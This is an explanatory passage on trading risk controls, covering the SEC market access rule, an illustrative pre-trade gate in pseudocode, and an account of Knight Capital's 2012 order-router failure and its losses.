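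Some brokers had given up their checks too. One vendor said that certain clearing firms, which are financially responsible for their customers' trades, had handed control of the limits to those customers "in the race to get more business" (Clark, Ranjan and colleagues, 2011, *What Tools Do Vendors Provide to Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*). A second vendor quoted in the same paper believed that firms always had at least some limits on price and size. Both may be right, since a limit can exist but be too high to stop anything. Staff at one exchange said that most market makers who could set their own limits there set them so high that they gave no protection (Clark and Ranjan, 2011, *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*).

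Trading firms, brokers and exchanges could each check an order, but some firms and brokers relied on the exchange's checks alone. All five exchanges in the study limited the size of an order and the number of messages a firm could send in a given time, but only one limited the total value a firm could trade. Stock and options exchanges said they couldn't judge a firm's total exposure, because a firm that sold shares on one exchange might have bought the same amount on another, and they couldn't see its trades elsewhere.

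Brokers were better placed to see a customer's total position, but their checks also varied. All five brokers in the study limited the size of each order. Three limited the position a customer could build up in a day, and three set credit limits. Only one limited the number of orders per second, which is a good way to catch a program stuck in a loop. Its customers probably needed this limit least, because they couldn't send orders directly to the market.

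Two of the four brokers that allowed direct access had seen a customer's program run out of control, as had two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange. A few firms said they would change old code and put it into live trading within minutes. One of them had two runaway programs, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

The Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in what caused these incidents. Hasty software changes caused some, and missing acknowledgements from an exchange caused others. The interviews are therefore good evidence that firms cut checks to gain speed, but they don't show that those cuts caused most runaway programs.

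The link between a missing check and a loss is clearer in a few cases. The futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million in February 2008, when a rogue trader placed orders outside normal hours. The broker had removed trading limits from its system to speed it up, according to the Chicago Fed, and the missing limits were one of several failures.

Later that year, a trading firm was selling itself to another, and the buyer asked it to switch off its risk controls near the end of the trading day as a test. Nobody knew that the controls had been blocking orders from a faulty trading system. With the controls off, that system bought $17 million to $18 million of securities in about 40 seconds. The firm couldn't put up the collateral for them and had to stop trading. The buyer's request had nothing to do with speed, but the case shows that removing a check can be dangerous because the check may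 have been hiding the fault it guards against.

### Other reasons to automate

Clark (2014), in *Market structure, incentives, and fragility*, attributes the growth of high-speed trading to competition, technology and regulation together. Several other causes could have produced much the same automation without a race.

US stock prices began to move from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2000. The usual step had been a sixteenth of a dollar, so the change raised the number of possible prices between $10 and $11 from 16 to 100. Quotes changed more often, and the flow of data soon exceeded what a person could read. The Chicago Fed calls the switch to decimal prices a significant catalyst for high-frequency trading. The switch would have pushed firms towards computers even without a speed race. But the step for most stocks has stayed the same since then, while the typical gap between Chicago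 and New York kept shrinking, so decimal prices don't explain why firms kept replacing their computers with faster ones.

The SEC's Rule 611 protects a quote only if the exchange can execute orders against it automatically, which put exchanges with manual quotes at a disadvantage. The rule probably spread automation faster and further, but it was not necessary for the race. The New York Stock Exchange had begun to automate its quotes two years before the SEC adopted the rule, and firms in London race without it. Some of the brokers Clark and Ranjan interviewed said it was unfair to blame high-frequency firms, since neither the rule nor decimal prices had been those firms' idea.

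One high-frequency firm traded more than two billion shares on a single day in October 2008, over a tenth of all US volume. No staff could have typed or approved so many orders. Options market makers may have to quote tens of thousands of contracts at once. In both cases people would be too slow even if firms weren't competing over microseconds. But the firms did not have to be large. Lime Brokerage said that many of its clients were businesses of one or two people, who might start in a basement with a computer and some new ideas.

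A company that rented out space near exchanges told Clark and colleagues that its growth came from brokers automating orders that large investors used to phone in, not from proprietary trading firms. Saving on staff is a plausible motive, since a program that buys shares for a pension fund over an afternoon doesn't need to win a race. The interviews give no wage figures, so it is hard to say how much labour cost mattered.

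None of these four causes gives a firm a reason to remove an automated check. Such a check requires no salary and can handle any number of orders, and neither decimal prices nor Rule 611 made it less useful. The SEC estimated that a new risk control system cost about $270,000 to build, so a broker might have gone without one to save money. That cost cannot explain why the trading firms in the Chicago Fed's study used more checks on some strategies than on others, because they already had the checks and chose not to run them all.

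Competition for speed is therefore the best explanation for why firms thinned their checks and removed people from split-second decisions to trade or cancel. The argument that it also forced firms to automate everything else is much weaker, because large investors' orders would probably have moved from telephones to software anyway.

### Firms that stayed slower

Firms needed speed to survive only in some kinds of trading. Those that made their living by quoting prices were the most exposed. Staff at an options exchange told Clark and Ranjan that fast firms with no duty to quote were taking profitable trades away from the exchange's official market makers, who did have that duty. Exchange staff also saw high-speed firms replacing more and more traditional market makers. In London, however, slower participants were still quoting prices in 2015, even though fast firms often traded against their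 outdated quotes before they could update them.

Many customers never wanted the fastest route. An interview in Global Trading's *DMA and the Buy-side* contrasts the high-frequency trader, who brings his own software and wants to reach the market as quickly as possible, with a customer who wants one broker to supply everything, including reliable settlement. A broker can serve the second customer well without making its checks microseconds faster. The broker that refused to allow direct access was still in business when it spoke to Clark and Ranjan. It had agreed to the interview to voice its concerns about the practice.

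Even some fast firms were losing interest in speed. Brokers said that anyone could now buy it, and that many customers were rethinking their strategies and focusing on it less. Some expected new profits to come from unusual sources of data. One vendor told Clark and colleagues that trading by hand on a screen might never disappear, and that it could decline in North America while growing in Asia, Africa and South America.

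## What the market access rule requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, stopped brokers from leaving out pre-trade controls to compete for fast customers. It has six paragraphs, (a) to (f), which the SEC (2010) explained in the release that adopted the rule. The SEC also used the release to reply to 47 comment letters, nearly all of which supported the rule's aim. The final rule differs little from the draft.

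### Who has to comply

Under paragraph (a), a broker-dealer has market access if it is a member of an exchange or a subscriber to an alternative trading system. Only broker-dealers can join an exchange, so every order that reaches one comes through a firm that the rule covers. Alternative trading systems may also admit subscribers that are not broker-dealers. Under the draft rule, these subscribers' orders could have gone in unchecked, but the final rule requires the broker-dealer that runs the system to check them. The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to 1,375 broker-dealers, about a quarter of all those registered.

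The rule covers stocks, options, bonds and any other security that trades on these venues, but not ordinary futures. It covers market makers' quotes as well as customers' orders, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a set of non-binding answers from the regulator's staff. A broker-dealer that reaches the market only through another broker-dealer has no duties under the rule. An order that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand needs only a manual check, but if any electronic system helps execute it, the check must be automatic.

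Paragraph (b) requires each covered broker to set up and maintain a system of controls that is "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The broker must also keep a written description of the system, which regulators can use when they examine the firm. The "reasonably designed" standard applies throughout the rule. It concerns the quality of the controls, so one bad order that gets through does not by itself prove a violation. It also lets controls differ between firms, since a broker for small investors faces different risks from one that serves high-frequency traders.

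Paragraph (b) also contains an exception for routing brokers. When an exchange cannot fill an order at the best available price, it may use a routing broker to pass the order to another exchange to comply with Rule 611. The routing broker only has to screen the order for errors, because another broker has just checked it.

### Limits on exposure and errors

Paragraph (c)(1) sets out the financial duties, beginning with a limit on total exposure. The broker has to set a credit threshold for each customer, which caps the combined exposure from that customer's orders. A broker that trades for itself also needs a capital threshold for its own account. If a new order would push the total over the threshold, the broker's system has to reject it before it reaches the market.

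SEC staff ruled out two shortcuts. In the first, called "chase and cancel", the broker lets the order through and immediately sends a cancellation. In the second, the broker scrambles the order so that the exchange cannot process it. Either way, the order still reaches the exchange, where it might trade or cause technical problems.

The threshold has to cover every exchange the customer can reach. A broker that runs a separate check at each exchange can comply by dividing the threshold among them. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million threshold and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker has to assume that the customer has used its full share at the other exchanges, so it cannot raise the limit at one even when the others are idle. A $300,000 order on a single exchange would then exceed the limit, even with most of the $1 million unused. A broker can avoid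 this problem by checking all the customer's orders together.

The broker also has to stop erroneous orders. Its system must reject orders that look like duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged individually or over a short period. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, but a comparison with the market price would catch it.

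Catching a program stuck in a loop requires a different test, because each of its orders may look normal. In the SEC's example of a runaway program, each order is worth only $6,000. A limit on orders per second, a test for duplicates or the total threshold would stop it.

Duplicate orders are hard to define because a high-frequency firm may have good reason to send the same order many times. The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop the duty to screen for them or to let brokers apply reasonable standards based on their customers' activity. The SEC kept the duty but accepted that a test for high-frequency traders may need to be more tolerant than one for individual investors. High-frequency traders, whose programs can do damage fastest, may therefore face the loosest test.

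### Legal checks

Paragraph (c)(2) requires the broker's system to block any order that would break a trading rule. For example, the system must stop an order in a stock that the exchange has halted, or a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares) if nobody has first located shares to borrow. It must also enforce any restrictions on which securities a customer or broker can trade.

Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The SEC expected brokers to vet users, verify their identity and keep the equipment physically secure. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of every trade immediately, but they can look for fraud and manipulation later. Brokers already had to obey the underlying laws. The rule added a duty to have systems that could apply those laws at the speed of automated trading.

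### Who controls the checks

Under paragraph (d), a broker can no longer rely on its customers' controls. It must have its own and keep them under its "direct and exclusive control". Its staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and nobody else may decide to change them.

The broker can still buy its software from another company or use tools that an exchange provides. The supplier may maintain the software and run it on its own premises, but may change a limit only when the broker tells it to in a particular case. The supplier must also be independent of the customer. The broker cannot just take the customer's word for this, and the SEC said it would look beyond formal ownership to any business relationship that could interfere with the controls.

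A limited exception applies when one broker sends its customers' orders through another. The broker with market access may see only a combined account, so it cannot tell whether one investor is buying from himself to create a false impression of activity. If the other broker has better access to the investor's information, the broker with market access can hand over the check for such trades after a thorough review and under a written contract. The exception covers only the legal checks, so credit thresholds and error checks must stay with the broker that has market access. That broker also remains responsible for any check it hands over.

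Paragraph (e) requires regular reviews of the controls, including a review of the whole market access business at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several commenters called this burdensome, and one argued that a chief executive would need to hire a consultant. The SEC replied that compliance staff would do most of the work and the chief executive would spend about five hours a year on it. Five hours is too little time to test complex software, so the certificate's reliability depends on the specialists' work.

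Paragraph (f) lets the SEC exempt a broker from the rule by order.

### A pre-trade gate

The rule leaves the programming to brokers. This simplified gate shows how the checks could fit together for a customer who is buying stocks:

```
function gate(order, open_orders, positions, limits):

    # Legal checks
    if order.user not in limits.approved_users:      return REJECT
    if order.stock in limits.blocked_stocks:         return REJECT

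    # Errors in a single order
    gap = abs(order.price - market_price(order.stock))
    if gap > limits.price_gap * market_price(order.stock):

return REJECT
    if value(order) > limits.order_value:            return REJECT

    # Errors over a short period
    if orders_in_last_second() >= limits.order_rate: return REJECT
    if copies_in_last_second(order) >= limits.copies:

return REJECT

    # Total exposure
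    exposure = value(positions) + value(open_orders) + value(order)
    if exposure > limits.hard:                       return REJECT
    if exposure > limits.soft:                       return HOLD

    add order to open_orders
    return ACCEPT
```

An order's value is its price times its number of shares. That value moves from open orders to positions when the order trades, and stops counting against the customer's credit if the customer cancels. The gate adds each accepted order to the open orders before it checks the next one, so that two orders arriving together can't both use the same remaining credit.

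Suppose a customer has a credit threshold of $1 million, which is the gate's hard limit, and a soft limit of $800,000. Each order can be worth up to $500,000 and must be priced within 10% of the market price. The customer has bought $400,000 of stock today and has open orders to buy another $250,000. It now sends three more orders, a few minutes apart.

| Order | Value | Total exposure with this order | Result |
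|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 5,000 shares at $20, market price $20 | $100,000 | $750,000 | Accept |
| Buy 2 shares at $2,000, market price $2 | $4,000 | Not calculated | Reject: price |
| Buy 6,000 shares at $50, market price $50 | $300,000 | $1,050,000 | Reject: total exposure |

The third order has a normal price and a value well under the limit for a single order, but the gate rejects it because the customer already has $400,000 in positions and, after the first order, $350,000 in open orders.

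### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order outright, while a soft block holds it until a person releases it. If the third order had been for 4,000 shares instead of 6,000, total exposure would have been $950,000 and the gate would have held the order. Someone at the broker could then have asked the customer whether the order was intentional. Before a released order goes to the exchange, the gate should check it again against the hard limit, since other orders may have used up the remaining credit while it waited.

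The rule requires a hard block at the threshold. Brokers may add a soft block below it, similar to the "early warning" alerts that the SEC suggested. According to SEC staff, a broker may raise the threshold after a customer has reached it if the circumstances justify doing so, but the broker must follow its own procedures and record the reasons.

Soft blocks suit a fund that can wait a few minutes for a telephone call. They are little use to a high-frequency trader, whose opportunity is gone before anyone reads the alert. They are also risky with a runaway program, because nobody can review 1,000 orders a second. Held orders do no harm until they are released, but staff who release them in bulk defeat the check.

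### Why open orders count

Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades. The broker would block new orders and cancel open ones once those trades exceeded the threshold. In the example above, this method would have let the third order through, because the customer had completed only $400,000 of trades. The exchanges could then have filled all the open orders before the broker had time to cancel them, leaving the customer with $1,050,000 of stock. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they enter the market, because exposure can build up quickly.

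Counting every open order in full has the opposite problem. High-frequency firms cancel most of their orders, so a full count greatly overstates what they are likely to buy. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade, if a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy. A simple version is

exposure = P + w × Q

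where P is the value of the customer's positions, Q is the value of its open orders, including the new one, and w is the share of orders that the broker expects to trade. The gate above uses w = 1. If only 4% of a customer's orders usually trade, the broker might set w at 0.04. A customer with no positions and a $1 million threshold could then have $25 million of orders open at once.

This discount is least reliable when a program breaks down, because w comes from the program's past behaviour. A faulty program might send orders that all trade immediately. At 1,000 orders a second worth $6,000 each, it would reach $25 million in about four seconds. The gate would normally close sooner, because each completed trade counts in full as soon as the exchange reports it, but those reports can be late. A broker that discounts open orders therefore also needs a strict limit on how many the customer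 can send per second.

### How high to set the threshold

The rule sets no dollar amounts. The SEC expects a broker to look into each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, choose a threshold, document the decision and adjust the threshold when circumstances change. SEC staff call this a matter of "reasonable business judgment" and say a broker should be ready to show why it chose the threshold and how the threshold meaningfully limits exposure (SEC staff answers).

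Suppose the customer in the example usually reaches $600,000 of exposure in a day and has reached $900,000 on its busiest days. A threshold of $700,000 would block legitimate trades on those busy days. It could also add to the customer's risk by blocking a trade meant to offset an earlier purchase. A threshold of $50 million would never block legitimate trades, but it would let a faulty program build up more than 50 times the exposure the customer had ever needed. The threshold should be above the customer's exposure on its busiest legitimate day and below the exposure that would endanger the broker if the customer could not pay. If no figure meets both conditions, the customer is too big for that broker.

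A total threshold protects large firms less well. If a firm's ordinary business requires a threshold of $500 million, a program that keeps buying one small company's stock can do great damage long before it reaches that limit. Separate limits for each stock or sector would stop it earlier, and the rule requires them "where appropriate". Deutsche Bank worried that regulators could penalize a broker for not having them. The SEC replied that each broker has the flexibility to decide what suits its business. That doesn't remove the worry, because a broker may learn only after a loss that its judgement was unreasonable.

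The threshold can also miss risks from a customer's other trading. A broker should consider the customer's trading in all markets when it sets the threshold, but SEC staff say the broker only has to count securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems toward it. Futures trades and orders sent to wholesalers do not count. A customer could pass every check under the rule while building up futures losses it cannot pay.

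### What the SEC expected it to cost

The SEC estimated these average costs:

| | Initial cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, per broker | $51,000 | $47,300 |
| Legal and compliance work, per broker | $32,200 | $34,800 |
| Total for 1,375 brokers | $114.4 million | $112.9 million |

The technology figure is based on the assumption that 95% of brokers already had a suitable system and could upgrade it in about two weeks, while the other 5% would need about three months to build one. A broker could instead rent a system for up to about $4,000 a month per trading venue.

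Some brokers thought these figures were far too low. Pershing, a large clearing firm, expected the technology to cost $500,000 to $1 million a year. Wedbush Securities, another broker, expected more than $2 million. The SEC replied that costs would vary widely and that its averages were low because most brokers already came close to complying.

Both sides could be right about different firms. At the SEC's own rental price, a broker connected to ten venues would pay $480,000 a year, close to Pershing's lower figure. But if all 1,375 brokers paid $1 million a year, the total would be about 12 times the SEC's estimate. That total is implausible because many of the brokers are small or already had controls.

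The SEC probably underestimated how much work remained. It had assumed that 95% of brokers needed only a two-week upgrade, yet in 2011 it gave brokers more time to build controls for credit and capital thresholds.

### Objections and replies

Some trading firms were more concerned about delay than software costs. A committee of the American Bar Association warned that checks would make some small firms' trading programs too slow to work. The trading firm Jane Street wrote that small firms needed sponsored access to compete with larger ones on speed and exchange fees.

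The SEC conceded much of this, accepting that the rule could reduce trading volume, limit some small firms' algorithmic trading and lead small brokers to merge. It concluded that preventing unchecked access justified these effects, but it put no dollar value on the lost trading or the disasters avoided, so its conclusion rests on judgement. Wedbush had complained about the expense, but it supported applying certain filters to every order because no firm could then gain speed by skipping them.

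Other commenters thought the rule went too far. The Chicago Board Options Exchange questioned why it should cover anything besides naked access. The SEC answered that a broker's own orders can also contain errors or exceed its capital, and that firms with sound controls would have to change little. Knight's 2012 loss, which came from its own router, supports the SEC's first point.

Several brokers feared that an order passing through a chain of firms would face the same check at each one. The rule avoids this by requiring only the broker with market access to run the checks. Brokers earlier in the chain may still run their own.

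Commenters also disagreed about who should run the checks. Some brokers wanted exchanges to do more, since an exchange knows its own rules and can treat all orders alike. The SEC welcomed exchange controls as an addition but kept the main responsibility with brokers. This makes sense for credit thresholds, because an exchange cannot see a customer's trades on other exchanges. The argument for exchanges is stronger for simple price and size checks, which don't depend on those trades.

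The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' own technology could work just as well. Lime Brokerage suggested letting a broker buy a customer's system and then disable the customer's control over it. The SEC refused to let brokers rely on any system that a customer had designed or built, because customers would in effect be policing themselves. Customers can still add stricter checks. The SEC's restriction may exclude some good software, but it makes a customer's programming mistake less likely to affect both its trading program and the check meant to stop it.

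### The changes proposed in 2026

The SEC's June 2026 proposal to abolish Rule 611 would change only paragraph (b) of the market access rule, by removing the exception for brokers that route stock orders between exchanges to comply with Rule 611. The core duties in paragraphs (c), (d) and (e) would stay the same.

If the SEC adopts the change, a broker that still routes stock orders for an exchange would have to apply the full set of controls, not just screen for errors. Brokers that route options orders would keep their exception, because a separate plan governs the options markets. The SEC estimates that no broker that routes orders to comply with Rule 611 is a small firm.

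## What went wrong inside Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital had been subject to the whole market access rule for eight months when its order router, SMARS, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

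### Old code and a reused flag

SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which filled a parent order by sending one child order after another. A counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter within Power Peg, but nobody noticed because Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

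The defect did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange prepared to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, in which trading firms compete to offer small investors prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quotes. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. A "yes" would start the new program on an updated server but Power Peg on a server that still had the old code, so reusing the flag was safe only if Knight updated every server.

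SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems.

### Why the orders never stopped

A simplified version of Power Peg shows what the counter did:

```
function power_peg(parent):
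    filled = 0
    while filled < parent.shares:
        executed = send_child_order(parent)
        filled = filled + executed       # the counter
```

If the parent order is for 500 shares and each child order trades 100, the loop runs five times and ends when `filled` reaches 500.

Without the counter, the code looks like this:

```
function power_peg(parent):
    filled = 0
    while filled < parent.shares:
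        send_child_order(parent)
```

Now `filled` stays at zero no matter how many shares trade. Zero is always less than 500, so the loop keeps sending child orders past the fifth until someone stops the program or disconnects the server. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of trouble were automatic e-mails sent before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' pre-market orders caused an internal system to send messages that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of them by the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Even someone who read one might have found it reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to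 be disabled.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process 212 small orders from retail customers and sent a stream of child orders for each. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. Because this account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

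Exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot, but Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble finding the fault. The technology staff looked for it while SMARS was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag:

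| Server | Effect of a flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|
| Seven servers with the new code | The new program runs correctly |
| Eighth server, with the old code | Power Peg runs without its counter |
| The seven servers after staff removed the new code | Power Peg runs without its counter |

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, compared that morning's volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. It peaked at six times the average at 9:58 and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

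Press reports say the exchange ended the episode. According to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), it called several times, then shut off Knight's trading about 45 minutes after the opening. It had limited power to act sooner because most of its measures against erratic trading depended on price swings, while the first sign of trouble was unusual volume. In its findings, the SEC says only that Knight stopped sending orders.

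| In about 45 minutes | |
|---|---|
| Parent orders processed by Power Peg | 212 |
| Executions | over 4 million |
| Shares traded | over 397 million |
| Stocks traded | 154 |
| Net purchases | about $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Net short sales | about $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |

Knight's router generated nearly 19,000 executions for each customer order and about 1,500 a second, averaging roughly 100 shares each. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

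### When Knight lost the money

The 45 minutes of trading left Knight with positions worth $6.65 billion. Its loss would depend on the prices at which it could close them.

Those prices were likely to be bad because Knight's own orders had pushed up many of the stocks it bought and pushed down many of those it sold. Suppose a runaway program buys a $10 stock until the price reaches $11, paying $10.70 on average. If the price falls back to $10 when the buying stops, the firm loses 70 cents per share when it sells. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the value of its positions, which fits price moves of this size.

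Knight could have lost some of the money during the 45 minutes. Nanex, a market data firm, thought that Knight's program was repeatedly buying at the offer and selling at the bid, losing the spread each time. International Business Times reported that Nanex had found 39 or 40 such trades a second in one stock, Exelon. But this pattern cannot explain most of the loss. Even if Knight had bought half of the 397 million shares and sold the other half for ten cents less per share, it would have lost only about $20 million.

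Knight spent the rest of the day reducing its positions. They fell from about $7 billion at one point to about $4.6 billion by the close, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch*. Brokers must hold capital against the risk of the shares they own, and Albinus reports in *Knight Capital's Surprise $7 Billion Bounty* that Knight still would not have had enough to open the next morning. The investment bank Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount.

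On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had exited the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Popper (2012) described this as "$10 million a minute". That average is correct for a 45-minute period, but Knight sold the positions, and so fixed the size of its loss, over a longer time. Knight Capital Group later put its trading losses at $457.6 million, and $3.5 million in professional fees brought the total to $461.1 million.

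### Which duties Knight breached

The SEC found that Knight had violated several parts of the market access rule, most of them for about a year before the failure.

| Failure at Knight | Duty under the rule |
|---|---|
| SMARS had no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it | Paragraph (c)(1): stop erroneous and duplicate orders |
| No automatic block enforced a capital threshold for the whole firm, and the 33 Account's $2 million limit could not stop new orders | Paragraph (c)(1): reject orders that exceed the capital threshold |
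| Nobody double-checked the installation or retested Power Peg, and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Paragraph (b): maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
| The written description of the controls left out important trading desks, one of them until July 2012 | Paragraph (b): keep a written description of the controls |
| Reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned | Paragraph (e): review the effectiveness of the controls at least once a year |
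| The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule | Paragraph (e): certify that the controls comply with the rule |

Knight also broke the SEC's rules on short sales. Many of the unintended orders were short sales, but Knight marked them as ordinary sales and had not located shares to borrow.

The missing blocks mattered most, because they could have limited the damage from any software fault. Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, but these all came before SMARS and could not catch a fault inside it. SMARS had a control that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not apply to orders like the 212, which arrived before the opening and were meant for the exchange's opening auction.

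The faulty certificate probably made no difference to the loss. The fault was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, and he believed he was certifying that the controls complied. The reviews behind the certificate were a more serious problem, because Knight had already had a warning. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks kept using data from a weekend test when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The same desk was missing from the written description of the controls until July 2012.

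The SEC's findings about installing and testing code go beyond limits on orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* compares these findings to a separate regulation on the reliability of market systems that the SEC had proposed in March 2013. The SEC based the findings on the general duty in paragraph (b) of the market access rule, so a broker could break the rule by handling software carelessly. When the SEC announced the case, Daniel Hawke, who led the enforcement unit that investigated Knight, said brokers must consider what would happen if any component of their systems malfunctioned.

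### A limit that could have worked in a second

The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but it was not connected to the software that sent orders. The published figures give a rough idea of how quickly a connected limit would have stopped the router. Adding the purchases and the short sales,

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds, so

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

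At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in about 0.8 seconds.

This calculation assumes the positions grew at an even pace, which they almost certainly did not. Market volume was only slightly above normal in the first minute and peaked nearly half an hour later. But even if the positions had at first grown at a hundredth of the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a minute and a half.

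We can use the same assumption to compare other ways of stopping the router. The losses below use Knight's actual loss rate of about 7%. They are probably too high for the smaller positions, which would have moved prices less. The $500 million threshold is hypothetical.

| Point at which the orders stop | Time after the opening | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 33 Account reaches $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
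| The whole firm reaches a $500 million threshold | 3.4 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |
| The exchange first calls | 5 minutes | $740 million | $52 million |
| The orders actually stop | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | over $460 million |

A real block would have been less exact, because child orders already at the exchanges could still have traded after the router stopped, and late execution reports would have delayed the count. At the average pace, each second of delay would have added $2.5 million to the positions.

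A hard block at $2 million might also have caused trouble on ordinary days. The account temporarily held several kinds of positions, and the SEC did not say in its findings how often the account went over its limit. If this happened often, a block would have repeatedly stopped a router that handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. Knight would then have needed a higher limit or a separate account for SMARS. During the 2012 failure, a $20 million block would still have taken effect in about eight seconds.

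Comparing the router's output with its input would have been more precise. If a customer orders 500 shares, the child orders that have traded or are still open should never total more than 500. Checking that total doesn't require anyone to decide how much money is too much, and it would have caught the fault when only a few hundred shares were involved.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on a web engineering blog, criticizes this kind of reasoning. It argues that a list of things people failed to do cannot explain why they acted as they did, and that a huge loss makes ordinary decisions look reckless in hindsight. The same decisions might not have seemed careless if Knight had lost only $1,000. The essay adds that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator, as aviation does, so the only official account comes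 from a regulator whose job is to find violations.

These are good reasons not to blame the technician or the people who received the e-mails. The settlement does not describe their workload or what else they were watching. These reasons do less to excuse the missing block, because a block does not depend on anyone noticing a problem under pressure. Knight also did not need hindsight to see the general risk, since it had lost $7.5 million to erroneous orders ten months earlier.

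### Was the speed race to blame?

The SEC's findings contain no evidence that Knight left checks out of SMARS to reduce latency. Some trading firms, by contrast, told the Chicago Fed they had cut checks to gain speed. The 212 orders came from small investors, whose trades did not depend on microsecond speed.

Knight competed on speed, but on a slower scale. Six weeks before the failure, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a House subcommittee that the average retail order now took less than a second, down from nearly 12 seconds in 2004 (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*). He credited competition for the improvement. But he wanted market makers to keep every quote open for at least one second, which would have made high-frequency market making very difficult.

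Competition for customers played a larger part. The exchange designed its programme to win back retail orders from firms like Knight. In the same testimony, Joyce urged the SEC to study the plan carefully before approving it. The SEC approved it in early July, and the exchange set the launch for 1 August. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* cites people briefed on the matter who said Knight wanted to take part from the first day for the extra profits and the bragging rights. At least two competitors said they had chosen not to write new software in time for the launch. An executive at another firm called the time between approval and implementation "incredibly quick".

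Some observers partly blamed the exchanges and the SEC for changing the rules too often. By early August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year and Nasdaq had made 93, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012). A decade earlier, about 30 a year was more typical for the New York exchange. Most of the changes were minor, but firms had to keep updating their systems. Christopher Nagy, a consultant to trading firms, said the firms needed more time to test.

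Knight had more notice than the July approval suggests. The exchange told Fortune that it had published the details the previous October and that Knight had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012. Knight's rivals do not seem to have had similar problems. Knight also made two of the mistakes long before the deadline, when it left Power Peg on its servers in 2003 and moved the counter in 2005. Checking eight servers for the new code is a small job, even in a busy week.

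The deadline probably made a mistake more likely, although the evidence for haste comes largely from unnamed people, some at rival firms. But the deadline does not explain why a mistake on one server could cost $460 million. Knight could have added the missing blocks at any time since the SEC adopted the rule in 2010. The race for microseconds had even less to do with the cause, although high-speed automation made the damage much greater, because no group of people could have made 1,500 mistaken trades a second.

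### Which trades the exchange cancelled

Exchanges can cancel trades that are clearly mistakes. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. The six were American Reprographics, China Cord Blood, E-House (China) Holdings, Quicksilver Resources, the Reaves Utility Income Fund and Wizzard Software. In these stocks, it cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, NPR reported.

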